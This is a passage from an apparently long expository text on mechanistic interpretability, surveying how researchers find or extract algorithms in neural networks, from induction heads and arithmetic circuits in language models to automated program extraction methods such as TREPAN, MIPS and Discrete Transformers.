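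This can take a very long time. The limit is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the logarithm of the number of birds. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. Chazelle also proved that the limit cannot be made much lower. No simulation could run long enough to establish this, so it shows what proofs can add once somebody has stated the rule.

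In this case, though, modellers wrote the rule themselves instead of reading it out of a bird's brain. Chazelle warns that just specifying a natural algorithm may take an arbitrarily large number of variables, whereas a few equations describe much of physics.

### Reverse engineering without source code

Researchers often explain mechanistic interpretability by comparing it to decompilation. A compiler translates source code into a binary file that a computer can run, and a reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover something like the source. In Olah's version of the comparison, from *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a network's weights are the binary and its architecture is the machine that runs it.

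The daily work of interpretability research is much like reverse engineering software. Researchers have a complete system that they can run, alter and run again, but its parts are unlabeled. A reverse engineer has to work out what each memory location holds, and an interpretability researcher looks for the directions that represent features. Researchers were already extracting rules and automata from neural networks in the 1990s, before the comparison to reverse engineering became a slogan.

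Reading a trained network differs from decompiling ordinary software because the network never had any source code, as Olah points out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone decompiling software knows that a readable version once existed and can look for the functions and loops that programmers like to use, but someone reading a network can't count on finding such familiar structures.

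The network may also contain parts that were useful early in training and remained after a later algorithm replaced them. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Neel Nanda expected this to happen in some networks but knew of no example.

There may not be a short description to find, because most configurations of a machine don't have one. Thompson's chip had 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible configurations, but there are fewer than 2¹⁷⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,700 bits, so fewer than one configuration in 2¹⁰⁰ can be described that briefly. The same argument applies to a network's weights, but less strongly, because training does not pick weights at random and a short description of what matters can leave out many of their details.

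Researchers therefore have to find out by trying whether a particular trained network has a short description. Jonas and Kording make the same point about the brain. If it is simple, people can guess a model and correct it through experiments, but if it isn't, this process may never arrive at an answer. ARC can read every weight of its network for finding the second-largest number and run any experiment on it, yet most of that network remains unexplained. Nobody knows whether it has a short explanation.

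## Do large language models run algorithms or collections of heuristics?

A large language model is far bigger than ARC's partly explained network and performs many more tasks, so there is even less reason to expect a short explanation of the whole model. Researchers who study single skills inside these models disagree about what they have found. Some report procedures much like those in small networks, while others report heuristics, which are narrow rules that each help with some inputs. This second group thinks the model gets the right answer because many of these rules favour it.

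The difference matters to anyone who hopes to extract an algorithm. A procedure for addition fits on a page and works for numbers that never appeared in training, while a collection of heuristics needs more rules for every new range of inputs and can fail just outside the range it covers.

### Induction heads

The clearest algorithm found so far in language models continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given "red fox saw red", it predicts "fox". It uses two attention heads in different layers:

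1. At every position, the first head looks one position back and copies in the identity of the word there.
2. At the last position, the second head, called an induction head, looks for an earlier position whose copied word matches the current word. It then copies that position's own word into the prediction.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | red | fox | saw | red |
| Copied by the first head | none | red | fox | saw |

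The current word is "red", and only position 2 has "red" in its bottom row, so the prediction is "fox". The rule doesn't depend on any particular word, so it also works on invented names and random strings. If "red" had come before two different words, the head would divide its attention and favour both.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence for larger ones. Copying a pattern is much simpler than calculating a new answer, and the evidence on arithmetic is more mixed.

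### Addition as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic arithmetic operations. To find which components mattered, they used activation patching, which means overwriting one component's activations with those from a different problem and measuring how far the answer shifts.

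When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit still recovered 96% of the full model's score for the right answer, which shows where the computation happens but not how it works.

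They then looked at single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and no single neuron determines the answer.

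Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types with an automatic test, which checked whether the problems that most strongly activate a neuron overlap with those that fit a given rule. The test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. This high percentage is less impressive because the researchers chose the types after looking at the neurons.

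Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems that type applies to. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons that matched several features of a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

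The rules also help explain mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score. Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from earlier in training already relied on such rules, and the final set built up gradually. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign that a different method had come first, unlike in the modular addition network, where waves replaced memorised answers.

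### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59, a model can add the positions on each circle separately:

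| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

This is the Clock method from modular addition, used with several clocks at once. The line distinguishes between 95 and 195, which have the same position on every circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on one sum and replacing its representation of the first number with a helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the model's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses. It worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't fully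 explain how GPT-J represents numbers.

In GPT-J, they also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Formulas based on the helix, fitted to the inputs of about 1% of the neurons, gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

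Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that performs the addition, though they suspect that the MLP layers do it using the angle-addition identities. They also found weaker evidence that Llama3.1-8B represents the sum as a helix, and think this model probably uses a modified method.

A straight line is simpler than a helix, but it doesn't account for how accurately GPT-J adds. When the researchers fitted a line to the model's number representations, the fit was almost perfect (an R² of 0.997), yet adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these right. Neighbouring numbers on a long line are so close together that a small error lands on the wrong one. A circle with ten positions leaves much more room between them.

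The helix also fits GPT-J's errors. More than 70% of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which suggests that the model isn't just failing to carry a 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the problem arises when the later layers convert the helix into an answer, because numbers that differ by 10 share a position on three of the four circles.

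### Following 36 + 59 through Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features, most of them inactive at any given time. They traced which features led to an answer, then suppressed some of them in the original model to check whether this had the predicted effects.

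For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- *Approximate size.* Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
- *Last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1.

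The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A neural network needs some intermediate step of this kind, because no neuron that adds up separate contributions from two digits can respond only to pairs with a given sum. If a neuron responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its totals for both pairs are above zero. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must also be above zero, and the neuron responds to that pair even though its sum is not 5. A neuron for one particular pair of digits avoids this problem.

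Suppressing features gave results that mostly fit the two paths. Without the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning would predict 92.

The "6 and 9" feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 and 9" feature, the predicted year became 1998. Because the model reuses the rule in such different settings, the rule is more like a subroutine than a narrow heuristic.

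### Can all three accounts be right?

The three studies agree on more than their titles suggest. In the two studies of open models, attention heads gather the numbers and MLP layers do most of the computation. All three studies also find that some parts of the model track the rough size of the answer and others track a repeating pattern, such as its last digit. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms. Applying a threshold to a wave that repeats every 10 numbers would produce the same response, as the helix account predicts. On that account, the size and last-digit paths in Claude correspond roughly to the helix's line and circles.

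The main disagreement is about how the model combines the two numbers. The Clock method would multiply waves, using one formula for all pairs of digits, while Claude's features look like a table with separate entries. A table would also fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the neurons they studied each cover only some inputs. Since Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the multiplication, the evidence currently favours something closer to a table, at least in Claude. GPT-J could still work differently.

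"Algorithm" is a fair description of the overall method, which is to find the size and the last digit separately and then combine them, but "heuristics" better describes the parts that carry it out. None of these studies found a loop that could add numbers of any length. They all used numbers short enough to be a single token, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100.

### Keeping track of a shuffle

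Some tasks seem to require a loop. If someone repeatedly shuffles a row of cups, the obvious way to find the final order is to update the current order after each move. A transformer can make only a limited number of these updates in a single forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers simulate automata, machines with a finite number of states that move to a new state with each input. A transformer can combine the moves themselves instead of following the state step by step. With eight shuffles, the first layer combines each neighbouring pair, the second combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into one shuffle with the same effect as all eight. Each extra layer doubles the length the transformer can handle. The paper proves that this works for every such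 automaton.

Some tasks, such as telling whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s, allow an even shorter route. A single attention head can measure the share of 1s across the whole input, and an MLP layer can turn that share into "odd" or "even". But the MLP layer needs to handle every possible count. A recurrent network avoids this problem by switching between two states each time it reads a 1, however long the sequence.

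Transformers trained by Liu and colleagues learned shortcuts for a wide range of such tasks, but the shortcuts generalised poorly to input lengths not seen in training. Models trained to write down intermediate states learned the step-by-step method instead. A model can then read each state back from its own text before computing the next, so its number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

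In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for these methods in small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, which they fine-tuned on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. They first worked out what several algorithms would look like inside a model. For example, if a model combines shuffles in pairs, then fours, then eights, the number of early positions that no longer matter should roughly double with each layer.

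Li and colleagues found no model that followed the shuffles one by one. Some models matched the doubling pattern. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used something like the doubling method to find the rest. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that their tests could rule out algorithms but not prove that a model uses exactly the one it matches.

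Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to roughly the training length and much worse on longer ones. Models that used only the doubling method generally did better on the longer sequences. In the others, the odd-or-even answer stayed correct at greater lengths than the full order did.

A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the drop, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and seven doublings already cover 128 shuffles, while twelve would cover 4,096. More likely, the models learned to combine moves only at the positions they had seen in training. A program that used the doubling method would give correct answers at any length, so it would be more accurate than the network it came from and a poor guide to where the network fails.

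### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of a procedure in a commercial language model describes how the model predicts where a line of text will end. Models learn to do this because much of their training text has lines of fixed width. The task is hard because a model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the input doesn't include their lengths.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line, using text with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. In their main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide, the current one has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word and the space before it need nine characters, but only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

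The procedure has four steps:

1. *Estimate the number of characters so far.* Several attention heads in the first layer look back to the start of the line. How they divide their attention depends on how many tokens have passed. Each head in effect multiplies a number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then adjusts for long or short words. Together, five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the second layer refine it.
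2. *Store the count on a curve.* The counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that fits almost entirely within six dimensions. As with the helix for addition, this leaves more room between neighbouring numbers than a straight line would.
3. *Compare the count with the line width.* The widths of earlier lines lie on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head respond when the end of the line is near. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model uses several with different offsets.
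4. *Compare the remaining space with the next word.* The model stores these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the stored count with other values, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also looked for text that might disrupt the counting heads. In listings of code changes, the symbols "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some heads attended to it as well as to the line break. The model then no longer predicted a new line, an error that an ordinary character counter would never make. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

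The first step of the procedure adds together a set of rough estimates, so here too an algorithm rests on heuristics. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model determines a single width when earlier lines differ, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

A helix appears to describe the representation less well for longer lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports how closely another language model's representation of character counts follows an ideal helix. The fit had an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning the model on line breaking raised these figures only to 0.73 and 0.19. The poor fit does not prove that the model miscounts, since it could store larger counts on a curve of a different shape. But a formula for the curve based on short lines would be wrong for long ones.

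### Does a large network have to be readable?

These cases might be lucky exceptions, because some computations have no useful summary. A standard example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Its program is public and each step is simple, but it mixes the bits so thoroughly that nobody knows a quicker way to predict the result than running it. If a network learned something like this, researchers could read every weight and still find no description of the computation shorter than the weights themselves.

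The usual reply is that networks, unlike the hash function SHA-256, learn from a world with regularities. Trees, cars and sentences have recurring parts, so a network that predicts them well should contain matching structure.

There is good evidence for part of this reply. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as one would expect from text written in base ten. Gurnee and colleagues cite other work that found similar curves for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. Training is also unlikely to produce a network that computes SHA-256. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its fingerprint, so an almost correct version of the algorithm would do no better than guessing, and gradient descent would have no small improvements to follow.

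However, structure in a model's representations does not guarantee that its procedure is readable. The helix clearly reflects base ten, but finding it did not explain how GPT-J adds. A network can also be far more orderly than SHA-256 and still consist of millions of rules, too many to read even if each one is easy to understand.

Many facts about the world have no short description. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The procedure of finding the state and then its capital is short, but no formula generates the list of states and capitals, so the model has to store it. The researchers also found a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas and operates alongside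 the two-step one.

The regularity of the world is therefore a reason to expect readable steps in large models, but not a short description of a whole model. Even a perfect analysis would have to list much of the information in a language model as a table.

### How much of a large model has anyone explained?

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the examples they published were a biased sample. Their replacement for the MLP layers also had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

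Their method took the attention patterns as given, so it could show what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to particular positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features. This matters because the comparison between a line's length and its width happens inside attention heads.

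In Llama3-8B, an open model, the neurons important for each of four arithmetic operations make up about 1.5% of each layer in half of the layers. As a rough estimate, that is at most about 3% of the model's MLP neurons, even if the operations share none. Nikankin and colleagues described what these neurons do on short arithmetic problems, but many of them probably have other roles in ordinary text.

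Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals, partly because researchers first have to find the right parts to study. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first searched directly for a character count and made little progress. They did not yet know that the model stores the line width separately, and only at line breaks. They learned this from features that an automatic method had produced, and needed many more experiments to work out what those features meant.

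## How can a program be extracted without a person reading the weights?

Gurnee and colleagues explained line breaking by hand, but large models have far too many skills for people to explain each one that way. Some researchers are therefore trying to automate the job. Their methods take a trained network and produce a program, formula or flowchart that runs without the network. So far these methods work best on small networks that do one simple task.

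### Decision trees

An extraction method can work without looking inside the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch.

One of their networks predicted heart disease from 13 facts about each patient, using data on 303 patients. A standard tree-building program such as C4.5 uses only those records. Each question divides the records into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of the tree depend on only a few patients. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating artificial patients who fit the answers so far and using the network to classify them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. Its questions can also combine conditions, as in "are at least two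 of these three things true?"

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees have about ten questions each. They are more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoter task could be due to chance.

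TREPAN uses only the network's answers, so it would work on any classifier. Craven and Shavlik count this as a strength, and it is one for someone who just wants a readable substitute. But TREPAN's decision tree can't show how the network reaches its answers, and it disagrees with them in about 4% to 14% of cases.

### State machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores everything it remembers about a sequence in its hidden state, so a method that sorts the hidden states into groups can recover more of the procedure. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the hidden states of a well-trained network form clusters. They guessed that each cluster stands for one state of an automaton, and they extracted the automaton like this:

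1. Divide the range of each neuron, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. Every combination of intervals is a box.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and feed in each possible symbol. If the result falls in a new box, that box becomes a new state. If it falls in a box that already has a state, just record the transition.
3. Repeat from each new state until no new boxes turn up, then merge any states that behave identically.

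Take the task of telling whether a sequence has had an odd or even number of ones. A made-up network for it could have a single neuron, *s*, that starts at 0. As in Omlin and Giles's networks, the weight on the hidden state depends on the current symbol:

- after a 0, new *s* = σ(8*s* − 4)
- after a 1, new *s* = σ(4 − 8*s*)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network's answer is "odd" if *s* is above 0.5. With two intervals, the method finds two states:

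| State | Value of *s* when first reached | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0.018, so stay below | 0.982, so move above |
| Above 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.979, so stay above | 0.021, so move below |

This table is a complete program for the task, and producing it took four runs of the update rule. It does not record the numbers 8 and 4, which could change considerably without affecting the result.

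With only one interval, every value of *s* falls in the same box, and the method finds a useless machine with a single state. With a hundred, the values 0, 0.018 and 0.021 fall in three different boxes and the high values in two more, so the method first finds five states, which the last step merges into the same two. Omlin and Giles look for the smallest number of intervals, *q*, that gives a machine that is right on all the training examples.

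The extracted machine can be more reliable than the network because it is always in exactly one of a finite set of states. Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight neurons to recognise sequences defined by a random ten-state machine. With 1,000 training examples, the networks misclassified 0.84% of sequences of up to 15 symbols but 4.61% of sequences of 100 symbols. They attribute the extra errors to the network's internal states becoming less stable as a sequence gets longer. An automaton's states stay stable at any length, but this means it describes the network's behaviour on long sequences poorly.

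Dividing each neuron's range into two intervals gives 256 boxes for eight neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The method explores only the boxes the network reaches, but a fixed grid still becomes impractical for networks with hundreds of neurons. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) therefore refine the grouping of network states during the search.

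The researchers used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given sequence belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. To answer that, the researchers built another automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagree on a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, the method splits one of them.

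For the parity network, L* would propose the right two-state machine after trying the empty sequence, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The second machine would still treat the empty sequence and 1 as the same state. Running the network on both sequences would show that L*'s machine is right to separate them, so the method would split the region containing them in two. The machines would then agree and the search would end.

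Every state in the final automaton corresponds to a difference in how the network classifies some sequence, so the method never adds complexity that the network lacks. It can miss some of the network's complexity, though, because agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either one matches the network. For some networks, the search takes so long and produces such large machines (over 30,000 states) that Weiss and colleagues stop it early and keep the latest proposal.

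They applied this to networks that had scored 100% on both training and test data for simple languages. Some of these networks had not learned the intended language, and the search quickly found short sequences that they misclassified. Extraction was therefore useful even though the correct program was already known.

### From a recurrent network to Python

A state machine with thousands of states is still a large table. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the table with formulas. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns a recurrent network into a short Python program in five steps, with no human involvement.

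MIPS trains recurrent networks of different sizes to find the smallest one that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It tries five random seeds at each size because training may succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

**MIPS simplifies the weights before extracting a program.** Even a tiny network's weights usually look random, because there are many equivalent ways to store the same information. A network that has to remember two numbers could store their sum and difference instead, as long as later weights undo the change. MIPS looks for a version of the network in which the stored numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of adding the last five numbers, one line of the program extracted without this step was `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With this step, the line became `next_b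 = a`, and the whole program passes each number down a row of five variables and adds them up.

**MIPS turns hidden states into bits or integers.** In the network for adding binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as two bits. In other networks, the states lie on a regular grid. For example, if a neuron takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

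**Build the table and find a formula.** MIPS can now list the next state for every combination of current state and input. For parity, the table has four rows:

| Current bit | Input | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

It then looks for the simplest formula that fits. For this table, the formula is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the two bits differ. For tables of integers, it first tries a linear formula, and if that fails, it searches all formulas of up to six symbols.

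**Write the program.** MIPS puts the formulas into a template with a loop. Shortened and with clearer variable names, the program that Michaud and colleagues obtained for parity looks like this, where `^` means XOR:

```
odd = 0
for i in range(10):
    odd = odd ^ bits[i]
    answers.append(odd)
```

For binary addition, the two bits were the current digit of the answer and the carry. With `c` and `d` as the input digits, the formulas are `next_a = b ^ c ^ d` and `next_b = b+c+d>1`. This is the ripple-carry adder taught in introductory digital electronics courses. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for writing programs that a computer can prove correct, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly. Testing all of the roughly one million pairs would also have worked, but longer numbers would require a proof.

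Some of the programs are correct but harder to read. The one for running totals starts at 884, subtracts each input, and then subtracts the result from 884. The one that checks whether two bits are both 1 includes a formula with six alternatives, although `and` would have been enough.

### What MIPS can and cannot solve

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and required a program that was right every time. It solved 32. They also note which part of MIPS each task calls for, and grouping the results that way shows where the method works:

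| Type of formula the task needs | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as adding up recent numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical, such as XOR | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas on integers | 27 | 5 |
| Not expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS nearly always succeeds when a straight-line formula is enough, and it usually fails when it has to search for something more complicated. It extracted a program for addition modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 through 8. It also failed to extract one for finding the largest number so far in a sequence, an algorithm that ARC's researchers had read out of two neurons by hand.

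The benchmark leaves out tasks that the recurrent networks failed to learn, so all 30 failures are failures of extraction. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for them. Some networks have noisy hidden states, and a few wrong entries in the table are enough to prevent any short formula from fitting it. Other networks don't have separate states. For example, a network that reports the most common digit so far can store the answer as a continuous quantity, and rounding this to integers destroys it. Converting states to bits would also become impractical for larger networks, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

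The researchers also gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30. It missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved, including computing the difference between the last two numbers, and solved 11 that MIPS missed. This comparison is badly dated, because GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024 and language models have since become far better at programming. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had to guess each rule from lists of ten numbers, whereas each recurrent network trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples.

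Michaud and colleagues made the comparison to show that the two approaches complement each other. They argue that MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms, since it learns from examples rather than from human code. That may be true in principle, but any programmer could have written the 32 programs it found.

### Formulas for parts of a network

MIPS's search for a formula is a form of symbolic regression. Searching over a whole network quickly becomes infeasible, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Splitting the network into parts makes the search much smaller. If a network has two parts and each needs a search through a million formulas, searching them separately means trying two million formulas, while searching for both at once means trying a trillion pairs.

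*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to graph neural networks, which suit systems of interacting objects such as planets. One part of the network computes a "message" for each pair of objects, and another adds up the messages each object receives and predicts what it will do. During training, the researchers encouraged the network to use as few numbers as possible in its internal representations. They then ran symbolic regression on the separate parts.

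The formulas included the correct force laws and Hamiltonians (expressions for a system's energy). They also made better predictions than the network on data unlike the training data. This makes sense if the formula is the true law, since a law of gravity applies at any distance, while a network has only learned to match it over the distances in its training examples.

In this case, the readable structure came partly from the network's design. A physicist who expects forces between pairs of objects can choose a network with a separate part for pairs, and the formula for that part is then a candidate for the force. Within each part, however, symbolic regression does not use the weights, and neither does TREPAN. It finds a formula with the same outputs, but the part may compute them differently.

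Deep distilling also depends on a specially designed network. Newswise describes it as an automated method that learns from data with "essence neural networks" and condenses them into rules, usually as computer code much shorter than the network. Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, who published the method in 2024, tried it on arithmetic, vision and optimisation. They reported that the code could solve problems far larger than any in the training data, and that it sometimes outperformed human-designed algorithms. These results are stronger than MIPS's, but they don't show that the method would work on an ordinary network trained by gradient descent.

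### Transformers that turn into programs

Superposition makes extraction harder for transformers. Symbolic regression needs a few inputs with clear meanings, but a transformer's residual stream usually mixes many features in overlapping directions. One solution is to constrain the model before training so that it can't mix features this way.

In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that can be translated automatically into Python. Their networks divide the work between attention and MLPs as RASP does, and each attention head or MLP module reads a few named variables and writes its result to a new one. After training, each head becomes a rule for which position to copy from, and each MLP module becomes a lookup table. The translation is exact because training could only choose among components that have a translation. The programs can still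 be long and hard to follow, since a lookup table lists the output for every case but not the logic behind it.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) set out to extract formulas instead of tables. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position. Each module appends its output to this list, whereas a standard transformer adds it to the existing values, so nothing is overwritten or mixed. Attention heads may only copy a number from one position to another. Apart from a final weighted sum that gives the answer, all the arithmetic happens in tiny MLP modules, which normally take two numbers and produce one.

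#### Choosing inputs gradually

Each module has to pick its inputs from the list. Gradient descent can't make this choice directly, because it works by small changes and there is nothing halfway between picking one variable and picking another. The Discrete Transformer therefore starts by giving each module a mixture of all the variables. Each variable gets a score, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly the scores affect the mixture.

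Suppose three variables have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Leaving aside some random noise that the method adds, these are their shares in the standard version of the calculation:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

Training starts at a temperature of 10, where the module mixes all the variables almost equally, and ends at 0.1, where it in effect uses only one. During training, the method also shifts to a formula that can make small shares exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the error falls slightly before the choices become definite, so the network solves the task with blends before its choices settle into a program.

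#### Testing the attention heads

After training, the extraction program records which positions each attention head attends to and tests for two patterns. In the first, the head always attends to the number a fixed distance back, such as the previous one. In the second, it attends to the largest or smallest number within the last few positions. If either pattern fits well enough, the program replaces the head with one line of code.

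Some heads match neither pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that these heads had no effect on the final programs, because their output was either unused or negligible. The list of patterns reflects the tasks the researchers chose, and people have to extend it for new tasks. When the researchers added a task that involves looking up a value by its key, they also had to add a test for heads that do this.

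#### Fitting formulas to the arithmetic

For each MLP module, the program collects inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR, a symbolic regression tool that evolves formulas by mutating and combining the best ones so far. The program then works backwards from the network's output, replacing each variable with its formula or copying rule until only the original inputs are left. The extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes.

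One of the tasks is the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let *x* be the current bit and *y* the previous one. In the extracted program, two attention heads both copy *y*, and one MLP module computes

*m* = 3.57(*x* − 0.41)(*y* − 0.41) − 0.61.

The output is −0.56*m* + 0.17*x* + 0.17*y*, after adding together the contributions from the two copies of *y*. Multiplying everything out gives

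0.99*x* + 0.99*y* − 2.00*xy* + 0.006,

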